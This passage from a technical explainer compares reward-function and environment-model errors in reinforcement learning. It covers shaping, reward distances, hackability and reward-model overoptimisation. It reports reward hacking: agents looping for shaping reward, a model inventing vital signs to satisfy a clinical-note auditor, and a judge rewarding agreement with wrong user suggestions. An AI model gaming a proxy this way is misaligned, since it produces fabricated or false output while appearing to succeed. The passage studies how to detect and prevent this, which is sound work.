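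The amount of misplaced probability is therefore a poor guide to how much reward the agent loses. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, give an example in which fitting a model to more data makes the agent choose worse. Their agents write machine-learning programs and have to decide which one to keep. Each run of a program produces one success bit and ten progress bits unrelated to success. The first program succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but each of its progress bits is 1 only 10 per cent of the time. For the second program, the figures are 30 and 90 per cent. If the model fits a single probability to all eleven of a program's bits, the best fit is 16 per cent for the first program and 85 per cent for the second. The agent then picks the second program every time and loses 0.5 in expected reward. If the same kind of model is fitted to the success bit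 alone, the agent picks the first program.

The conversion works for one policy at a time, because V depends on the policy. If V is the value of the best policy in the real environment, an agent that added γ(P − P̂)V to its reward could plan in the wrong model and still find that policy. But it would need to know the real probabilities to calculate the correction.

### What the comparison depends on

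The factor of 50 compares an error of 0.01 in reward with an error of 0.01 in probability, which are in different units. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states a version of the simulation lemma that allows any maximum reward, and the transition term is proportional to that maximum. If the maximum were 10 instead of 1, the ratio would be about 500 if the reward error stayed at 0.01, but still 50 if the reward error also grew to 0.1.

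At γ = 0.99, a reward error of about 0.5, half the range of possible rewards, allows the same loss as a transition error of 0.01. Proxy rewards with errors that large are easy to write. The vacuum cleaner's reward for dirt collected is off by twice as much, and it did more harm than the model that underrated sucking.

The extra horizon factor also depends on whether mistakes have lasting effects. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse agents that learn entirely from simulated experience, with a learned model predicting each next state and a learned reward scoring it. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that small changes in the state have limited effects. If the predicted next state is never further than δ from the real one, then

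|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)δ/((1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π)))

L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly. The bound requires γL_f(1+L_π) to be below 1.

With γ = 0.99, L_r = 1 and a policy that ignores the state (L_π = 0), the coefficient on the model error is about twice the coefficient on the reward error if every displacement halves with each step (L_f = 0.5). It is 99 times as large if displacements never shrink (L_f = 1). A model of a room that drifts back to the same temperature whatever the agent does therefore needs far less accuracy than a model of a machine that may break.

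Typical misjudgements are also much smaller than the bound. Timor and colleagues checked 525 combinations of environment, policy and flawed model. The median misjudgement was about 1/29 of the bound in a standard family of control problems and 1/286 in a synthetic family, although the largest came within about 0.1 per cent of the bound. Mastin and Jaillet likewise think cases that reach their own bound are unlikely to arise in practice.

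How often an agent receives a reward matters as well. In their analysis of program-writing agents, Lee and colleagues consider a run with H stages and a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end. If an agent predicts each stage with a transition error of at most ε_sim, and then scores the predicted result with an error of at most ε_eval, its expected loss satisfies

Loss ≤ 2(min{1, Hε_sim} + ε_eval)

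With ten stages and both errors at 0.01, the model error contributes 0.2 and the scoring error 0.02. The scoring error does not grow with the number of stages because the agent collects only one reward. Lee and his co-authors therefore recommend predicting directly which program is better instead of simulating each program's run. Their system, trained on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run, picked the better one in 79.4 per cent of new pairs, compared with 53 to 62 per cent for general-purpose language models. The general-purpose models had no such training, so the gap can't be attributed to skipping the simulation alone.

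These bounds don't show which error is larger in a real system. Timor and his co-authors measured how quickly each shrinks with more data, in a synthetic environment where randomly initialised neural networks determine the rewards and the next states. Ten times as much data cut the squared reward error by a factor of about 9, but the squared error in the next state by a factor of only about 1.3. They suggest this is because a reward is a single number while a state has many dimensions, and they caution that the exact figures depend on their set-up. If this pattern is common, an agent that learns both from plentiful data will end up with a fairly accurate reward and a much less accurate model, so the model will be the greater danger. But the experiment assumes that the agent can observe the true reward. If the agent observes a badly designed proxy instead, it will only learn the proxy more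 accurately from more data, even though its ordinary experience still shows it where its transition probabilities are wrong.

Model errors that come from limited data are less harmful than the worst case suggests. In Jamieson's lecture, the agent observes the outcome of every action in every state the same number of times, then plans with the observed frequencies. A simple proof based on the simulation lemma shows that total observations proportional to the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the effective horizon are enough. But the agent only needs the observed next states to have about the right average value, not every probability to be accurate. A proof that uses this fact and the variance of those values reduces the total to one proportional to the number of states and the cube of the horizon. With 1,000 states and a horizon of 100, that is 100,000 times fewer observations,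 ignoring constants and logarithms. Jamieson also shows that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer in general.

Randomness does not always help this much. Tětek and colleagues analyse an agent whose transition probabilities are off by ε in a random direction, independently for every possible history. In their example, where one failure ends all future reward, the expected loss is about 11 points out of 100 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. In their matching example with random reward errors, the loss is 0.5 points. In this setting, the transition errors do not shrink with experience, and planning steers the agent towards histories where they happen to be favourable.

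The two kinds of error can interact, even though the bounds add them. The simulation lemma's recursion counts reward errors in the states that the learned model predicts, including states that could never occur. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, illustrates this with a simple video game in which a ship fires bullets at targets. The learned model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch around it, and after a few steps it produces images that the real game would never show. The game's rules do not determine a reward for such images. In the experiments, planning could fail catastrophically even with a "perfect" reward function, one that is correct in every real state. Talvitie obtained good planning from the same kind of flawed model by training the reward function on the states that the model produced.

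## Which differences between reward functions change behaviour

The vacuum cleaner's entire loss disappears if its designers subtract 1 point every time it dumps dirt. Under the new proxy, sucking once and then waiting still earns 1.00, but sucking and dumping forever earns 0.53 instead of 5.26, so the agent cleans the floor and leaves it clean. Yet the new proxy has a larger uniform error than the old one. The true reward for a step that begins with a clean floor is 1 whatever the agent does, and the new proxy gives −1 for dumping there, so the largest error doubles from 1 to 2, and a bound based on it would guarantee nothing.

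Under the new proxy, the three policies in the original example are worth 1, 0.53 and 0, one-ninth of their true values of 9, 4.74 and 0. The same ratio holds for every other policy that starts on a dirty floor. The differences between the two rewards cannot affect behaviour.

### Scaling, shifting and shaping

The rescaling and constant shifts described earlier are also harmless, however large a numerical gap they create. Skalse and colleagues point out that even a tiny gap can reverse the ranking of all policies, as happens between a reward function multiplied by a tiny positive number and the same function multiplied by the negative of that number.

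Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious harmless change. They were studying *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

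Suppose a robot starts in a hall that opens onto a corridor, which leads to a workshop. The robot earns a true reward of 1 on every step that begins in the workshop. On each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 50 and 100 for the hall, corridor and workshop, the shaping terms are as follows.

| From | To hall | To corridor | To workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
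| Hall (Φ = 0) | 0 | 45 | – |
| Corridor (Φ = 50) | −50 | −5 | 40 |
| Workshop (Φ = 100) | – | −55 | −10 |

If the robot walks to the workshop and stays there, it gains 45 on the first step and 0.9 × 40 = 36 on the second, then loses 10 on every later step. Those later losses add up to 81 after discounting, so the total is zero. If it paces between the hall and the corridor, it gains 45 and then loses 0.9 × 50 = 45 on each round trip, so the total is again zero.

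This happens on every path because the potentials cancel for every state after the first. The state at step t contributes +γᵗΦ when the robot arrives and −γᵗΦ when it takes its next step. The starting state has no arrival term, so the shaping terms always add up to −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. The shaped reward here has a uniform error of 55, so the uniform bound on the loss is 1,100 points. The robot actually loses nothing, and the most it could ever lose is 10 points.

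A constant shift is a special case. The vacuum cleaner's extra point per step is equivalent to a potential of −10 in both states. A potential also explains the effect of the penalty for dumping. If a clean floor has a potential of 10 and a dirty floor has a potential of 0, the true reward becomes 9 for sucking up dirt, −9 for dumping it and 0 for everything else, which is nine times the new proxy.

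When the added terms don't cancel, they can change which policy is best. If the robot gets 45 points for entering the corridor from the hall and no penalty for going back, pacing between them forever is worth about 237 points, against 53 for going to the workshop. In 1998, researchers who rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal found that it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly. Ng and his co-authors traced several well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping rewards that weren't potential-based. They also proved that any addition without this form can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment.

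If the environment is known, moving reward between an action's possible next states is also harmless, as long as the expected reward stays the same. For example, when an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Skalse and his co-authors use an earlier result that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and this kind of redistribution.

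These changes can still affect how quickly an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that has the potentials added to its initial action-value estimates. The choice of potentials can therefore speed up or slow down learning, just as the choice of initial estimates can.

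### Distances that ignore harmless differences

A useful measure of reward error should be zero for the vacuum cleaner's new proxy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure of this kind called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first rewrites each reward in a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

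S and S′ are states and A is an action, all picked independently at random. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the effects cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant shift. In the three-room example, every shaping term becomes zero.

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over some coverage distribution, which removes differences of scale, and converts it into a distance of √((1−ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. For an agent that optimises the proxy perfectly,

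Loss ≤ 16K‖R*‖₂ × (EPIC distance)/(1−γ)

where ‖R*‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward. K reflects coverage: it is the largest factor by which the best policy under either reward makes some transition more often than the coverage distribution includes it. With 10 states, 4 actions and a uniform distribution, K can be as high as 400. If the true reward has a typical size of 0.5, the bound then says nothing useful until the distance is below about 0.0003.

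In practice, agents could still get good results at much larger distances. Gleave and his co-authors trained agents in a maze where reaching the goal meant going round a wall. They used four learned rewards and one, "Mirage", that they designed to defeat the distance measure.

| Reward used in training | EPIC distance, random-movement data | EPIC distance, mixed data | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
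| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, so the distance between the two rewards is tiny when measured on that agent's data, yet an agent trained on Mirage performs very badly. Adding data from an expert that can get round the wall reveals the problem. Results for the two rewards learned from demonstrations also depended on which states the data covered. The learning method trains a policy alongside each reward, and those policies scored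 between −5.0 and −5.5, but new agents trained on the finished rewards went elsewhere and failed.

EPIC also needs the reward for impossible moves, such as jumping from the hall to the workshop. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate for such moves because it wasn't trained on them. Its alternative, DARD, takes the environment's transitions into account.

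Skalse and his co-authors have a different objection. EPIC compares the loss with the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good. They propose a family of distances called STARC, for standardised reward comparison, that also put each reward in a standard form, normalise it and compare, but do so for a particular environment. One standard form takes any fixed policy and calculates how much the agent would gain by taking a given action once before following that policy. For a vacuum cleaner whose fixed policy is always to wait, the results are:

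| Action | True reward | Original proxy | Proxy with dumping charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suck on a dirty floor | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Dump on a clean floor | −9 | 0 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each column by the square root of its sum of squares turns the true reward into 0.71 and −0.71, and the original proxy into 1 and 0. The distance between them is 0.77, on a scale where opposites are 2 apart. They differ because the original proxy rewards cleaning but does not penalise making a mess. The proxy with the dumping penalty becomes identical to the true reward, at distance 0.

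The guarantee covers any switch from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the proxy. The true value lost in such a switch, as a share of the range between the best and worst true values, is at most U times the STARC distance. For any pair of rewards, at least one such switch loses a share of at least L times the distance. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

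A measure can satisfy the upper bound and still be useless. For example, a measure that put every pair of different rewards at distance 1 would satisfy it with U = 1, because the loss can't exceed the whole range. The lower bound rules out such measures by requiring that, when the distance is large, some change of policy would raise the proxy and cause a large loss of true reward. EPIC has no such lower bound. Skalse and his co-authors prove that it can give a positive distance to rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. They also prove that any two measures with both bounds agree up to constant factors.

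The lower bound describes the worst change of policy, which an agent may never make. A proxy with small errors can have a positive STARC distance and still lead the vacuum cleaner to the best policy. A small distance in one environment also doesn't guarantee a small distance in another. Gleave and his co-authors give two rewards with the same best route through a grid when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, a detour away from a cliff is worthwhile under one reward but not the other. EPIC, which is meant to work across environments, gives a distance of 0.27 between them.

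In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and value loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Combining EPIC's standard form with a different way of measuring size gave a correlation of only 0.052. The distance is also difficult to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimates for rewards that really differed were all higher still.

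### Unhackable pairs

A stronger guarantee is that no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls such a pair of rewards *unhackable*. The earlier cleaning robot's rewards were unhackable, with true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2 for its three rooms and a proxy reward of 1 for each.

Once the robot can act at random, a higher proxy score can come with lower true value. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 2 and scores 1 on the proxy. A gamble that cleans all three rooms with probability 0.4 and none otherwise is on average worth 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 and scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Switching from the kitchen to the gamble raises the proxy score but loses 0.2 of true value.

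The general proof uses the same method. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing the two in different proportions produces every value in between under each reward. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture in true value and one in proxy value. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, as the gamble was. The pair can be unhackable only if the two mixtures are always the same, which means both rewards rank all policies identically. The one exception is when a reward values every policy equally, because no change of policy can raise or lower that value.

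The result also holds for policies that choose actions at random independently on each step, though the proof is longer. It holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are almost deterministic. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist.

Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, including one that misjudges a single room by a thousandth of a point. Hackability doesn't measure how much the agent would lose. The cleaning robot loses about 4 per cent of the attainable value by taking the gamble, while Van Roy's agent lost all of it, but the definition doesn't distinguish the two cases. A proxy can also be hackable even if the agent would never make the bad switch, as with a robot that has time for every room. The paper suggests a more lenient version that ignores reversals where the loss is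 less than some ε. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving.

### Does accuracy predict the trained policy's value?

Calculating a reward distance requires the true reward, which nobody has for language models. Developers usually train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then measure its *accuracy*, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Researchers have tested whether accuracy predicts how good the resulting policy is, using another reward model or a set of benchmark tasks in place of the true reward.

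A reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy fairly well when the model only picks the best of several finished answers. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the true reward for the others. They measured how much of the improvement available from the true reward each policy achieved. The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.75 when the reward model picked from a set of answers and 0.61 when it was used to train the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

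*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicted results better when the model was used to pick the best of 16 answers than when it was used for PPO training. Across 113 reward models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. In 17 PPO runs, accuracy helped to identify poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they had been built from a different base model than the policy, so choosing the top model on the benchmark could lead to a worse policy.

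The weakest results come from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), who trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their adjusted measure does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answers all score below the policy's current average, since training will make those answers less likely anyway. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

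A robotics experiment is more encouraging. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a reward model predicted a robot's progress on a five-point scale. In three simulated tasks, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained on the model. They compared versions of the same model at different stages of training, including one with no training on the task. Predicting which of these versions will produce better policies is probably easier than choosing between several good reward models from different developers.

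Part of the difficulty is that optimisation is imperfect. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The minimum training time for a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. The same reward model can give well-separated scores to the answers of one policy but nearly equal scores to those of another.

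In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed test. But in a sample of eight groups of four answers from late in training, it scored the answers within each group almost identically. The training algorithm learns from score differences within a group, so these scores gave it little to learn from. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters spread the scores further apart and produced the best policy in the comparison.

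Some errors in a proxy reward even help. Shang and his co-authors analyse a policy that is much more likely to give a mediocre answer than the best one. Training raises an answer's score inside the model at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, the best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, and all others have a reward of −1. The mediocre answer's score then rises about 90 times as fast as the best answer's at first, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1 prevents this.

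They found the same effect when training a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work.

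## Errors that are small on average but large in rare cases

Developers fit a learned reward to examples so that its error is small on average, then check it on more examples from the same source. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on the squared error of rewards fitted this way, averaged over the prompts and responses that the data came from. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses agents penalised for changing their behaviour, makes the much stronger assumption that the error is limited for every context and action. A sample can't confirm this assumption, because it can easily miss rare errors. If a reward badly misjudges one output in a thousand, a random check of 100 outputs will miss the problem about nine times in ten.

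Such a miss matters because optimisation favours outputs with high proxy scores, so it can make a rare, overrated output the most common one, as happened with the dirt under the rug.

### One bad answer in a thousand

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a very simple example. A language model gives either a good answer, with a true reward of 0, or one of several bad answers, each with a true reward of −1. The proxy scores the good answer correctly but gives every bad answer a positive reward m. Suppose m = 1 and the language model initially gives bad answers with total probability 0.001. The proxy is wrong by 2 on those answers, so its mean squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

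Developers usually train language models with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The sum runs over all outputs x, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average proxy reward minus KL/β. The number β is the *optimisation pressure*, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(βR), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

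π_R(x) ∝ π₀(x) e^(βR(x))

At β = 5, the bad answers' weight grows by a factor of 148, from 0.001 to 0.148, while the good answer's weight stays at 0.999. The bad answers then have a probability of 0.148/(0.148 + 0.999), or about 0.13. At β = 10, the factor is about 22,000 and their probability is 0.96.

Making the bad answers rarer gives little protection. They reach a probability of one half at β = 6.9. If they had started out a thousand times rarer, with a mean squared error of 0.000004, they would still have reached one half at β = 13.8.

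### A bound that includes coverage

The first theorem in *How to post-train on a surrogate* relates the value loss to the average error and to coverage. Value here means the average true reward minus KL/β, so the loss includes the penalty. It is the best value attainable under the true reward minus the value of the policy trained on the proxy, and it satisfies

Loss ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × Var(R* − R)

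The bound uses the variance of the reward error over the outputs on which developers check the reward. It uses the variance because an error that is the same for every output does no harm. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, over all outputs, of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability in the check. The theorem uses the largest value of this factor across policies trained on every blend of the proxy and true rewards.

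The proof starts from the blends r_t = (1−t)R + tR*, which run from the proxy at t = 0 to the true reward at t = 1. The loss is exactly

β ∫₀¹ (1−t) Var_t(R* − R) dt

where Var_t is the variance over the outputs of the policy trained on r_t. None of these policies produces any output more often than the coverage factor times its frequency in the check. Each variance is therefore at most the coverage factor times the variance in the check. The integral of 1−t is one half, which gives the bound.

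In the example, if developers check the proxy on outputs from the starting policy, the variance of the error is 0.003996. The ratio is largest for the bad answers under the policy trained on the proxy alone.

| β | Probability of a bad answer after training | Coverage factor | Actual loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 2.7 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 129 | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 957 | 1.60 | 19.1 |

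The bound is less than twice the actual loss at β = 1, about six times the loss at β = 5 and twelve times at β = 10. It is useless at β = 10 because it exceeds the loss of about 1.7 from a policy that gave only bad answers. Part of the excess arises because the theorem allows a variance of 3.8 for every blend at β = 10, although an error that is always either 0 or 2 cannot have a variance above 1. The theorem also applies the worst coverage to the whole path, although the probability of bad answers falls below one half once the true reward makes up 16 per cent of the blend.

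The uniform error gives a simpler bound. The proxy overrates outputs by between 0 and 2, so the loss is at most 2 at any β. This is tighter than the coverage bound at β = 10 but looser at β = 1 and β = 5. A reward that is wrong only in rare cases is therefore fairly safe under weak optimisation, which can be shown using the average error but not the uniform error.

Developers can also use the theorem to decide which outputs to check. If half the outputs they checked were bad answers, the coverage factor at β = 10 would drop from 957 to 2. In the bound, this factor multiplies any error that remains after the developers correct the proxy.

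### Why better learning methods still need coverage

Since the bound is so loose, one might hope that a cleverer method could do without coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* proves that none can in the worst case. The learner receives labelled responses to prompts, chosen by some fixed policy, and may use them in any way it likes. It also has a finite list F of candidate reward functions. For every learning method there is a true reward that makes the expected loss at least

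(1/48) × [ √(Cε) + R_max √(C log₂|F| / N) ]

Here ε is the smallest average squared error that any candidate reward achieves, not the uniform error it stood for earlier. C measures coverage. For each prompt, consider­ing only the responses that at least one candidate ranks first, let p be the probability of the one that appears least often in the data. C is the average of 1/p over prompts. R_max is the largest possible reward and N is the number of labels. The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not.

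A response with probability 1/C in the data adds only 1/C times its squared error to the average squared error, so its error can be as large as √(Cε) while the average stays at ε.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.0001. In the proof's construction, every prompt has two possible responses, one of which makes up only 1 per cent of the data. For half the prompts, all the candidate rewards score both responses at 0.5, but the rare response's true reward is either 0.64 or 0.36, depending on the prompt. Collecting more data doesn't help the learner find out which, because the construction uses more prompts as N grows, so the learner still gets only about one noisy label, a 0 or a 1, for the rare response to each of these prompts.

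The proof guarantees an expected loss of at least 0.018 from these prompts. If the rare response were 100 times rarer and the average squared error 100 times smaller, the guaranteed loss would be the same. Someone who saw only the average would think the reward had become much more accurate.

This result is consistent with the modest losses found for uniform errors. The uniform error in the example is 0.14, and the loss is in proportion to it. The average understates the reward's error because it gives little weight to the responses where the error occurs.

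An agent can still reduce how much coverage it needs by being pessimistic, which means subtracting a penalty from the scores of policies that the data cover badly. Suppose the average squared error is at most γ_N², ignoring any error common to all responses to a prompt. An agent that picks the highest-scoring response then loses at most 2√(C−1) γ_N, while a pessimistic agent loses at most 2√(C*−1) γ_N, where C* measures coverage of the best policy alone. For example, if γ_N = 0.05 and the data-collecting policy chose the best response half the time, but chose another response that could look best only 1 per cent of the time, the limit is 0.995 for the first agent and 0.1 for the pessimistic one. The pessimistic agent has to know γ_N and how often the data-collecting policy chose each response, which may be hard in practice.

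### Correcting the proxy where optimisation will lead

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested whether developers could prevent the damage by choosing better examples to label. In their main experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. Another language model, the auditor, provided the proxy reward by scoring how complete each note was. Doctors could not review thousands of notes, so a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for the true reward. Terra rated each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counted invented findings.

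The auditor gave credit for vital signs whether or not anyone had measured them. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures. The auditor gave the note 18 points out of 18. The stronger model rated its quality at 0.5 and counted six invented values.

Notes like this were rare before training. The researchers labelled eight notes and had another model rewrite the auditor's scoring rules to fix any mistakes the labels revealed. They compared two ways of choosing the eight. One took typical notes from the untrained model. The other, *envelope sampling*, took notes from a model already trained on the uncorrected auditor, with extra weight on those to which this model assigned low probability. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over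 three runs.

| | Before training | Auditor corrected with typical notes | Auditor corrected with envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original auditor | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

With typical notes, training left the model worse than it was before training, even though its completeness score went up. The damage would not have been visible in a shorter run. After 32 updates, only 0.5 per cent of notes in either group had three or more invented vital signs, and quality was almost the same. The size of the later damage is uncertain, because one of the three runs produced 26 of the 38 notes behind the 19.8 per cent, but quality ended below its starting level in all three.

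A second experiment avoided the noise of training by calculating the optimised policy directly from the formula. This was possible because the language model, which was answering trivia questions, could choose only between the correct answer and a wrong one the user had suggested. The researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user. Optimisation at β = 4 raised the model's error rate from 3.1 per cent to 37.7 per cent. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the true reward for every answer they labelled. The error rate was still 33.5 per cent after 256 draws from the original model, but only 2.1 per cent after 256 envelope draws. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the original model. Because the researchers deliberately built in the judge's mistake, the experiment shows how hard such mistakes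 are to find, but not how common they are.

The number of labels needed depends on how far each one generalises. Suppose each label corrects only its own answer, and 100 equally likely bad answers have a combined starting probability of 0.001. Finding them all would take about 519,000 draws on average, or 519 even if every draw were a bad answer. Eight clinical notes were enough because the rewritten rules applied to every note with invented vital signs.

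A simpler option is to label outputs from the model trained on the uncorrected proxy, without any reweighting. This worked just as well for the clinical notes. After 64 updates, 1 note in 192 had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 in 192 for envelope sampling and 29 in 192 for labelling typical notes. The simpler method can fail when the proxy overrates several things by different amounts. In a simulation with four bad outputs, which the proxy scored at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, the optimised policy mostly produced the first and rarely the others. After 64 labels the loss was still above 3.4, while envelope sampling had brought it below 0.2.

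In its theoretical form, envelope sampling gives each output the highest probability it could have after training on any reward close enough to the proxy, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. This minimises the worst-case coverage factor over those rewards. But the theory assumes that the true reward is one of them, which developers usually can't verify.

### Planners find the model's mistakes too

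A learned model of the environment has the same weakness, because a planner chooses the actions that the model predicts will turn out well. Suppose a delivery robot with γ = 0.99 can earn a reward of 0.95 per step on its main route, for a discounted total of 95. Each of ten shortcuts gives a reward of 1 per step, but every trip through one carries a 10 per cent chance that the robot breaks down afterwards and never earns anything again. The robot's model copies the frequencies in a log of 100,000 steps, which includes ten trips through each shortcut.

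If the model is right about the main route, its average transition error over the log is less than 0.0001. An error that small in every state would limit the loss to about 2 points. But each of the ten shortcuts has a 35 per cent chance of getting through its ten trips without a breakdown, so there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one does. The model gives that shortcut a zero risk of breakdown and a value of 100 points. The planner therefore uses it on every step, but its true value is 9.2 points, so the planner loses 86 of the 95 points it could have had.

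As the number of rarely tried shortcuts grows, so does the chance that one of them looks safe by luck. Ten trips without a breakdown are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a breakdown chance of up to 26 per cent. A pessimistic planner would assume that rate, value the shortcut at less than 4 points, and keep the robot on the main route.

Planning several steps ahead adds another difficulty, because the model makes each new prediction from a state it predicted itself. The planner can then rely on states that are nothing like the data, such as the impossible images in Talvitie's video game.

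Part of the claim that model errors do more harm than reward errors still holds in the delivery robot example. A mistake of the same size in the same rare place is much worse when it hides lasting damage. Suppose a failed trip through a shortcut only means a dropped parcel, so the robot earns nothing on that step and then carries on. The same log would now lead it to overestimate the shortcut's reward by 0.1, instead of underestimating the chance of a breakdown by 0.1. It would still choose the shortcut, but it would lose only 5 points instead of 86.

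But rare reward errors are often much larger than 0.1. The auditor, for example, gave full marks for vital signs that the model had made up. If one of the shortcuts really earned nothing and the proxy gave it 1 per step, the robot would lose all 95 points, although the average reward error over the log would be only 0.0001. The comparison in which model errors lost about 50 times as much value as reward errors assumed that both had the same limit everywhere. Developers who know only the averages can't tell which error is more dangerous, because either one could be far larger where the optimised policy ends up.

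## How the loss grows with the strength of optimisation

The clinical auditor that had been corrected with typical notes did little harm after 32 training updates but a lot of harm after 128, although its errors had not changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. As they optimised harder, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

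### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, because human judgements would have been too expensive for so many measurements. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy using two methods: reinforcement learning with PPO, and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

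They measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

Best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

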